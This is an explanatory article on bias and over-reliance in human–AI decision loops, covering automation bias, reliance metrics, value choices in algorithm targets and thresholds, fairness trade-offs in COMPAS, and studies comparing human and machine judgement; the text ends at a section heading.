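# AI as objective guide and human as executor: bias and over-reliance in human–AI decisions

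## The assumed roles of AI and human in a decision loop

A decision loop is a repeating sequence in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes a recommendation, a person reviews it, someone acts, and the result may influence later recommendations. Banks use such loops for loan applications, hospitals for scans, and employers for job applicants. The reviewer has formal authority to accept or reject the recommendation. An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation.

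Many of these arrangements assume that the AI contributes objective judgement and the human contributes only emotion, error or execution. On this view, the reviewer should carry out what the AI recommends. Few organisations say this outright, but it shows in their procedures, for instance when managers must justify every override but need not justify accepting a recommendation. The view has some evidence behind it, since psychologists from Paul Meehl in the 1950s onward have found that statistical formulas often predict at least as well as experts.

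When a recruiter approves a ranked shortlist, the assumed division of roles is that the software has measured the applicants and the recruiter can only make the result worse by acting on a hunch. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader writes that much of the choosing is over before anyone clicks "approve", because the system has already ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default. People the recruiter never meets make many of those earlier choices.

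### Who judges at each step

Suppose 400 people apply for a sales job and the software passes 20 names to the recruiter.

1. Someone at the employer or the software vendor chooses what to predict. "A good hire" is not a quantity, so they pick a stand-in, such as first-year sales, a manager's rating, or staying for two years. This is a human judgement about what the job is for, and each stand-in can produce a different ranking.
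2. Developers assemble the data, usually records of past applicants and employees. They decide which years, offices and details to include. Earlier managers made the ratings and hiring decisions that fill those records.
3. The model computes a score for each applicant. Nobody judges the individual applicant here, though developers chose the type of model and the kind of error that its training penalises.
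4. A manager or developer sets the threshold. Passing 20 names instead of 60 saves interview time and loses more good applicants. How to trade one cost against the other is a human decision that no score contains.
5. Designers settle the display. They can show the 20 names in rank order or alphabetically, with reasons or without, and they decide whether the recruiter can open the other 380 applications at all.
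6. The recruiter reviews the list. This is the judgement that everyone can see. How much thought goes into it depends on the time available, the access to the underlying applications and the trouble that an override causes.
7. Someone acts. A hiring manager interviews the applicants and makes an offer, exercising judgement again, perhaps with the ranking in view.
8. The employer records an outcome, often a supervisor's opinion of the new employee. The rejected applicants have no outcome on file, so a good applicant whom the system ranked too low never shows up as an error.
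9. Developers retrain the model on the new records or leave it alone. They decide what counts as success. If they treat the recruiter's approval as confirmation, an approval given without reading comes back as evidence that the ranking was right.

People make fresh judgements at every step except scoring, so a recruiter who defers to the score is largely deferring to other people.

### From Fitts to Bainbridge

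The habit of dividing work by what people and machines each do best goes back to the early years of air-traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) contains the list that engineers still cite. Fitts and nine colleagues credited people with detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long periods, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They credited machines with applying force quickly and smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once.

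Fitts's list therefore assigned judgement to humans, and popular accounts still do. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, questions the common hope that machines will bring speed and accuracy while people bring context, judgement and accountability. Treating AI as guide and the human as executor assigns judgement to the machine instead. This is not obviously unreasonable. Fitts warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, point out that machine learning has since given computers a form of inductive reasoning. They defend the list as a good approximation of how engineers automate, which is to give machines the tasks they do better than people. They also report that Fitts later called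 the exercise "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Readers of Fitts's list often miss the same chapter's discussion of monitoring. Fitts held that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. He also held that a controller cannot take over intelligently in an emergency without having followed the traffic just before it. He advised that machines should generally monitor people, but in the recruiter's loop the person monitors the machine.

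In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned this worry into a general argument. She studied process plants and drew further examples from flight decks. She observed that designers may see operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system. But designers make errors too, and they leave operators the tasks they do not know how to automate. Operators must then monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for much more than half an hour, and the skills needed to take over meanwhile decay from lack of use.

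Bainbridge called it an impossible task for operators to confirm that a computer's decisions are acceptable when the computer was installed because it decides better than they do. She also remarked that an operator who merely carries out the computer's instructions is acting as a "transducer", a part that converts one signal into another, and that the computer could just as well activate a more reliable one. This is a problem for the assumed division of roles, because there is little reason to keep a human in the loop only to execute decisions. A human who is there to catch errors needs independent judgement and the means to use it.

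The problem of checking a system that is usually right carries over to present-day AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display does not apply directly, because a recruiter or a radiologist handles separate cases and can open each file. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) disputes the designers' other assumption, that human variability is a liability. It argues that few of the usual technical solutions would work without people who adapt.

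### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. The hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a recruiter invites a highly ranked applicant whose CV plainly lacks a required licence. An omission error is missing a problem, such as a forged certificate, because the system did not flag it.

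An experiment must be designed to detect omission errors, commission errors or both. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when decision-support software failed to give an alert than in a control condition without the software. Kahn and colleagues had people identify a military target, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them reconsider. Because everyone received advice, this design can detect commission errors but not omission errors.

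Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct AI advice. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion when people reject advice because it came from a machine. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists possible causes of under-reliance, including overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust after past machine errors. Over-reliance overlaps with automation bias but is not identical to it. A reviewer who carefully studies a hard case and still accepts the AI's wrong answer has over-relied on it, but has not necessarily ignored any evidence.

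Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice in each case. High accuracy alone does not meet this standard. Someone who approves every recommendation of a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, without ever having told good advice from bad. Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude. A reviewer with a long queue may rely heavily on a system they do not much trust.

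### Why published rates differ

Most researchers measure reliance by recording a first decision, showing the advice and recording a final decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this sequence in 20 of the 22 studies they surveyed. The informative cases are those where the advice contradicts the first decision. A reviewer who was right may keep the decision or abandon it, and one who was wrong may accept the correction or reject it. When the reviewer and the AI agree from the start, researchers cannot infer reliance from the outcome (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025).

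Researchers then have to choose a denominator, and the choice greatly affects the resulting rate. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases. The reviewer is at first right on 14 of those 20, but switches to the wrong answer on 7 of them after seeing the AI's advice. On the other 6, the reviewer's first answer is wrong and therefore matches the AI's, and the reviewer does not change it.

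| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the wrong answer, among all cases | 7 of 100 | 7% |
| Switches to the wrong answer, among cases with wrong advice | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Switches to the wrong answer, among wrong-advice cases first judged rightly | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Final answers matching the AI's wrong answer, among cases with wrong advice | 13 of 20 | 65% |

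All four figures describe the same reviewer on the same afternoon, but the first also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI made half as many errors and the reviewer's habits stayed the same, the first figure would fall from 7% to 3.5% and the other three would not change.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. They counted automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold and the second was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. This happened in about 7% of all AI-assisted evaluations, close to the 6% to 11% that earlier medical studies reported. Those evaluations include the ones where the AI was right and the error could not occur, so the figure does not mean that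 experts resisted 93% of the bad advice. Some experts might also have changed their answers after the two-week break even without the AI.

The 65% figure uses what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every final acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Ten of their 22 studies use this definition. Another ten count only cases where the reviewer initially disagreed with the AI, which corresponds to the 50% figure. The traditional count attributes to the AI's influence some errors that the reviewer would have made anyway. The narrower count excludes cases where the reviewer had doubts about their own wrong answer but lost them when the AI agreed.

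None of these rates covers the 80 cases in which the AI was right. Suppose that in these cases the reviewer is at first wrong on 24, accepts the AI's correction on 12, and never abandons a right answer. The reviewer's total then rises from 70 correct answers to 75. The AI alone would have scored 80, so the pair has not achieved complementarity, in which human and AI together decide better than either alone. The reviewer also gave way in half of the disagreements, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Researchers could therefore truthfully report better decisions, heavy over-reliance and no ability to tell good advice from bad.

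For numerical estimates researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their initial estimate toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it fully. A pathologist who starts at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.54 among general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI, compared with roughly 0.3 for outside advice in general. Because the measure records only how far people move, a high weight does not by itself show a mistake, and a weight of 1 is excellent when the AI is right.

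### Kinds of evidence

Conceptual arguments can show where human choices enter an AI's output, but not how much those choices change the results. Direct comparisons of accuracy test whether the AI is more accurate than people, but only on the outcomes in the records. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice isolate the effect of that advice, but under artificial conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses one study in which radiologists wrongly believed that the suggestions they saw came from an AI product, so the study measured their response to supposed AI advice, not to a working tool. Label experiments isolate the effect of the label by keeping the advice identical and varying only whether it is attributed to an AI or a human. Pooled analyses can show whether humans and AI together usually do better than either alone, but they average over very different tasks. Records from systems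 in use show how often reviewers override the AI, but only sometimes whether they were right to. Case reports and official inquiries can trace a single failure in detail, but not show how often such failures happen. Trials of remedies test changes such as cognitive forcing, which makes the reviewer commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. These trials bear directly on whether the human oversight that some laws now require can work.

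## Conceptual arguments that an AI's output is not neutral

In a 2018 Pew survey, 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions free of human bias, while 58% thought programs would always reflect it. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), by the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, starts from this split. Some of the disagreement may arise because "objective" can mean at least three things. A system is consistent if it gives the same output for the same input. It is accurate against a chosen measure if its predictions match the outcomes someone decided to record. It is free of value judgements if nothing in its output depends on anyone's view of what matters.

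A model can have the first two properties and lack the third. Suppose the employer filling the sales job trains one model to predict first-year sales and another to predict who will stay for two years. Each gives the same applicant the same score every time and predicts its own outcome almost perfectly. If the best sellers tend to leave early, the two shortlists will still differ. Both models are already accurate, so more data or better engineering will not show which list to use. The employer has to decide whether first-year sales or retention matters more.

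Johnson argues that it is impossible in principle to build a value-free algorithm for decisions about real people, even for an engineer with no selfish motives. Johnson sets aside two uncontroversial ways that values enter software, through records that contain the inequalities of the society they describe and through commercial pressure on engineers.

### The choice of target

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one widely used commercial product of this kind. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training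 objective, and to the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get. Their sample from one large academic hospital contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The developers had left race out of the inputs. They trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical spending in the coming year, as a stand-in for medical need. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had $5,147 in medical costs the following year and White patients had $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking the algorithm's spending predictions would therefore have revealed little sign of racial bias.

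At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function at the same score, so the finding does not depend on counting diagnoses. Differences in spending explain the gap. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to getting care and how doctors and patients dealt with each other. An algorithm that predicts spending correctly will therefore, on average, rank Black patients below equally sick White patients.

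To measure the effect on who gets a place, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

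| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these targets as a measure of who would benefit, and all three models predict reasonably well, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

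The developers had reasons to choose cost as the target. The programme exists partly to reduce spending, insurers record costs thoroughly, and non-profit hospitals and academics use the same target in similar tools. The target was also easy to change. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

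Human review had corrected far less than changing the target did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, and a gap that small could be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so doctors were not solely responsible for the shortfall.

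### The threshold and the cost of each error

Even a perfectly chosen target doesn't determine how sure to be before acting. Suppose a model estimates a probability p that a patient has a disease, and a doctor must decide whether to treat. Let C_FP be the cost of treating a healthy person (a false alarm) and C_FN the cost of missing a case, both measured relative to a correct decision.

1. If the doctor treats, there is a false alarm with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
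2. If the doctor does not treat, there is a missed case with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.
3. Treating is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN.
4. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN).
5. The doctor should therefore treat when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for treatment is 0.5. If a missed case is four times as harmful, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Suppose a model estimates a 30% probability that a patient has the disease. When the harms are equal, treating has an expected harm of 0.7 and waiting 0.3, so the doctor waits. When a missed case is four times as harmful, the expected harm of waiting rises to 1.2 while that of treating stays at 0.7, so the doctor treats, even though the model's estimate is the same.

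The data do not determine the ratio of these costs, just as they do not determine the length of the recruiter's shortlist. A developer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. In *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, Manley (2020) observes that developers often dismiss the question in this way. Manley's counterexample is a tool from Durham Constabulary and the University of Cambridge, whose designers explicitly gave more weight to "dangerous errors", such as bailing someone who then violently reoffends, than to "cautious errors", such as refusing bail to someone who would not have reoffended. The tool makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones. This does not mean its designers judged a dangerous error to be twice as bad, because the number of each error also depends on how many people reoffend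 and how well the model distinguishes them from those who do not.

Philosophers call the general point the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence that does not guarantee it. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson applies this to software that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable in a system that switches on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, adds that experts must also consider how readily other people will act on what they say.

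Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This fits some AI systems well. The guide to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, assigns the tool only to assessment and leaves interpretation and planning to court staff. A judge could use a score to decide on bail, and another official could use the same score to decide whether to offer support, each with a different threshold.

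Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that 30% is the right figure, which may also be wrong. Defenders of Jeffrey answer that reporting one's confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Johnson leaves open whether this defence succeeds, but argues that a system that only reported its confidence would have very limited uses. In practice, the display matters a great deal, because a reviewer who sees a well-tested probability can judge for themselves how serious each kind of error would be, while a judge who sees only the words "high risk" cannot, since someone has already applied a threshold.

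### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

COMPAS is also at the centre of the best-known dispute about what makes a score fair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared more than 7,000 COMPAS scores with records of rearrest over the following two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as White ones. Later analyses found that the scores were nonetheless calibrated, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate. Both findings were correct, and simple arithmetic shows how they are compatible.

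In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, 50% of group A and 20% of group B will reoffend. In both groups, 70% of the people a tool flags do reoffend (its precision), and the tool flags 70% of those who will reoffend (its detection rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged (70% of those) | 350 | 140 |
| Flagged in total, at 70% precision | 500 | 200 |
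| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 800 = 7.5% |

A person in group A who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to be on the high-risk list as a similar person in group B. Nobody built this difference into the tool. It follows from the general relation between the quantities:

false-alarm rate = detection × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)

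Detection and precision are the same for both groups, so only the last part differs. A base rate of 50% gives 50 ÷ 50 = 1, and a base rate of 20% gives 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25.

Equalising the false-alarm rates makes either precision or detection unequal. If the developers keep detection at 70% and let the false-alarm rate in group B rise to 30%, the tool wrongly flags 240 people there and rightly flags 140, so precision in group B falls to 37%. If they instead keep precision at 70% and lower the false-alarm rate in group A to 7.5%, the tool catches only 17.5% of future reoffenders in group A, against 70% in group B. The conflict disappears only in special cases, such as equal base rates or flags that are never wrong. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the fairness criteria people had applied to such tools cannot all hold when reoffending is more common in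 one group than in another.

Someone therefore has to choose, and the theorem provides no basis for the choice. Johnson points out that both sides in the COMPAS dispute rely on inductive risk. Critics argue that wrongly labelling a Black defendant as dangerous does especially serious harm, because Black people are already at a disadvantage in the American justice system. Defenders argue that judges would make more biased decisions without the tool. The problem of the target also affects the base rates, since ProPublica's data recorded rearrest rather than reoffending. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high.

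The theorem applies to any way of sorting people into groups, including, as Johnson notes, a judge's unaided decisions, so it is not an objection to machines in particular. Judges also have false-alarm rates for each group, though usually nobody has calculated them. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, considers unequal rates meaningful but treats every fairness measure as a possible sign that the wider system discriminates, never as a constraint to satisfy. Narayanan also argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap, people could still object to detaining anyone for a crime they have not committed, and no choice of fairness measure answers that objection.

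### Assumptions that the data do not supply

Johnson's most general argument applies to any learning from examples. Suppose that every successful salesperson in an employer's records had both previous sales experience and a local address, and that every unsuccessful one had neither. "Hire people with experience" fits all the records, and so does "hire local people". The two rules give different answers for an experienced applicant from another city, and nothing in the records settles which is right. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence is compatible with more than one conclusion. More records might settle this case, but however many there are, there will still be multiple rules that fit them all and give different answers for new applicants.

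Any person or program that learns from examples must therefore bring assumptions that the examples do not contain, such as a preference for simple rules. Computer scientists have proved versions of this, called no-free-lunch theorems, which show that every learning method does badly in some possible situations. Johnson uses the word "bias" for assumptions of this kind. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) explain in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that bias in this sense is normatively neutral and may be indispensable. They contrast it with the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account, in which bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. In *In Defense of Bias*, a reply to Johnson and other critics, Kelly argues that many standard examples of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination. A referee who clearly sees a foul and ignores it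 because the home side committed it is biased, even though the evidence left no doubt about the foul.

The two meanings of bias are easy to confuse. Every learning system is biased in Johnson's sense, even one that works well for everybody, whereas a critic using Kelly's sense has to name a standard and show that the system systematically departs from it. To connect harmless assumptions to social values, Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino. Longino argued that social circumstances affect which virtues scientists should appeal to when defending an assumption, even though common ones, such as simplicity and consistency with accepted theories, appear to concern truth alone. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. A single dose was simpler, and researchers took male metabolism as the standard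 case. About 20 years later, it emerged that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have had, which left many of them unfit to drive the next morning.

The best reply, in Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), is that needing assumptions does not by itself mean needing social values. Engineers can adopt an assumption because they believe it is true of the problem. One of Sterkenburg's examples is a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. Networks of that type check every part of an image for the same small shapes, which makes sense for handwriting regardless of anyone's politics. If nothing can ultimately justify our assumptions about the future, as David Hume argued, then moral values cannot justify them either.

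Sterkenburg nonetheless accepts that designing a real system always involves judgements that are not purely about truth. Engineers choose methods partly because they are mathematically convenient or need little computation. The digit reader's developers trained it on mail from the Buffalo, New York, post office, and it had trouble with writing styles absent from that mail. Judgements about convenience involve much weaker values than those in the Ambien case. The argument from underdetermination therefore applies to every learning system, but it shows less about any one of them than the arguments about targets and thresholds do.

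### Language models

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no single target like next year's medical spending. Developers first train it to predict text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers and written principles. These adjustments affect how cautious the model is, what it refuses to do and which opinions it presents as settled. Some developers publish their principles, including OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in what it calls a constitution. These documents are direct evidence that developers choose values for their models, though they don't show how closely the trained models follow them.

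Thresholds are harder to find in a language model. A recruiter who asks a chatbot whether an applicant is suitable may get a confident yes with no probability attached. Training gave the model a tendency to answer yes at a certain strength of evidence, but perhaps nobody weighed a bad hire against a missed good one. Jeffrey's division of labour then fails, because the recruiter has no probability to apply a threshold to. Chatbots can also be inconsistent, giving different answers to the same question, because they usually generate text partly at random.

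Attempts to remove one bias can introduce or conceal another. In an entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane writes that filtering offensive words out of training text disproportionately removes writing by and about minorities, including the language LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health. Birhane also cites 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models made racist associations based on African American dialect alone, even when a text did not mention race. Training with human feedback made the problem worse because it obscured the models' racist attitudes without reducing their covert racism. An employer who asked such a model about race could get an unobjectionable answer and wrongly conclude that it would treat all cover letters alike.

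### Testing a model and measuring its bias

The same research supports the strongest general reply to all these arguments, which is that people can test a model in ways they cannot test a person. A researcher can submit the same letter in two dialects thousands of times and compare the answers. Narayanan describes a test of Retorio, a product that assesses job applicants from video. When testers digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to a recording, the same applicant got a much higher score. A human interviewer cannot watch the same interview twice without remembering the first time. Narayanan also observes that bias is easier to quantify in one central system than in many scattered human decisions.

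Such tests can work with small samples. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) uses a method called AEquity to revisit the choice between health costs and health conditions as the target. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target.

Once someone has found a fault, the owner can sometimes correct it everywhere at once. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool after finding gender bias in it, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. But Narayanan counts only a small number of such successes and credits them to public scrutiny and the threat of lawsuits. Most large systems are proprietary, so the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had was unusual. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed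 bias audits, yet Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether the product predicts job performance. Even if a model could be inspected in principle, this does little to help a recruiter whose supplier does not allow it. Under central control, one poor choice of target can also affect millions of people before anyone notices.

An AI's output can fail to be neutral without being worse than a human's judgment. People also choose what to look for, decide how sure to be and generalise from limited experience, usually without writing any of it down. Manley, who is critical of claims to neutrality, reads the limited research as showing that machine-learning methods are less biased than human decision-makers. Direct comparisons are needed to establish whether they are also more accurate.

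Conceptual arguments cannot establish how large the bias is in a given system. Choosing medical spending as the target did so much damage because spending differed by $1,801 between equally sick patients of different races, which could be learned only from the records. If spending had followed illness equally closely in both groups, choosing it would still have been a value judgement, but it would have created no racial disparity. The fairness theorem applies to base rates of 50% and 49% as well as to 50% and 20%, but with base rates of 50% and 49%, the false-alarm rates in the example would be 30% and about 29%. If nearly all of a model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 will change hardly any decisions.

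## Direct comparisons of human and AI judgement

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before employers could buy AI. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or whether parolees would reoffend. The formula did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. Most of the formulas only added up a few facts, while the experts often had the same facts plus an interview.

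Later reviews reached much the same result. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies and clearly lost in 6% to 16%. The formulas' advantage was no smaller against experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview data. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies of hiring and found that assessments of applicants correlated at 0.44 with later job performance when a formula combined the information, and at 0.28 when people combined it by judgement.

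### Why a consistent rule can beat an expert

Suppose a recruiter rates applicants mostly by an unspoken rule that gives so much credit for experience and so much for a test result. The recruiter also gets tired, and sometimes sees a middling applicant straight after a very good one. The ratings therefore scatter around the rule:

rating = rule + scatter

If the scatter has nothing to do with how well people later sell, it spreads the ratings out without making them any more informative. A correlation is a covariance divided by the spread of each quantity, so

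correlation of ratings with sales = correlation of rule with sales × (spread of rule ÷ spread of ratings)

If the rule's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points and the scatter has one of 3, the ratings have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the rule's scores correlate at 0.50 with sales, the ratings correlate at 0.50 × 4 ÷ 5 = 0.40. A program that copied the recruiter's rule would therefore predict sales better than the recruiter, using no additional information.

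In 1970 Lewis Goldberg studied clinical psychologists who used personality-test profiles to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. He fitted a simple formula to each psychologist's judgements, and the formulas generally diagnosed more accurately than the psychologists themselves. In 1979 Robyn Dawes showed that even formulas giving every factor the same weight tend to beat experts. Choosing relevant factors and applying them consistently mattered far more than weighting them precisely.

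All this assumes that the scatter is meaningless. Meehl's own counterexample is a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Some of a recruiter's departures from the rule may also reflect important facts that the rule leaves out. The example above shows how strongly the departures must correlate with sales for the ratings to match the rule's correlation of 0.50. The ratings need a covariance with sales of 0.50 × 5 = 2.5 (measuring sales in standard deviations). The rule supplies 0.50 × 4 = 2, so the departures must supply the other 0.5, which requires a correlation with sales of 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.17. Below that, the recruiter would do better to follow the rule every time, whether the departures come from feelings or arguments.

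People also supply many of the inputs to formulas. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn had pathologists examine biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rate individual features and then judge the overall severity. The overall judgements did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' ratings of the features did. The pathologists had noticed relevant features but combined them poorly. So even in the research most favourable to formulas, people contributed useful information, not only emotion or error. Software can now read many images itself, which makes this division of labour between people and formulas less secure than it was.

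### Variation between judges

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of scatter "noise", or "unwanted variability in judgments". Solove and Matsumi quote the passage in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* and then argue against it. Noise between people can be as large as noise within one person. In a 1981 study that Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony describe in *Noise* (2021), 208 US federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. They were unanimous on whether to impose a prison term in only three cases. In one fraud case, the average term was 8.5 years and the longest was life.

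Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 how much harm such variation does in bail decisions. They trained a model on records of New York City defendants and simulated letting it decide whom to release. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while detaining the same number of people, or detained up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The records did not show what the detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones.

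Language models seem to be less noisy than judges as well. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, by Katz and Zamir (2026), compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model was closer to the judges' average criminal sentence than the judges themselves were.

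Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the sentencing study uses the judges' average as a cautious benchmark and infers that the models are probably nearer to the correct sentence than the judges are. This is plausible but not guaranteed. Suppose five judges choose 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years. They differ from their average of 5 by a mean of 1.6 years, so a program that answers 4 looks more accurate because it is only 1 year away. But if the right sentence was 8 years, the program is off by 4 years and the judges by an average of 3. Staying near the average is a good policy if the group is roughly right, but not if most of its members err in the same direction.

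A model can also be consistent on one question and inconsistent on another. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested several models by repeating identically worded questions distilled from real court cases. OpenAI's o1 gave less stable answers than Claude 3.5 but more stable ones than GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 picked the party that had won only slightly more often than chance, and Gemini 1.5 did worse than chance. Stronger models have since replaced all of these. Even perfectly stable models can disagree with one another. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, reports that GPT-5 advised breaking a contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Rizner, who works for a legal-software company, concludes that choosing a model is now an exercise of legal judgement. An organisation that replaces 50 inconsistent people with one model removes the differences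 between its decision-makers, but the answer its clients get may still depend on which model it chose.

### Two experiments with US federal judges

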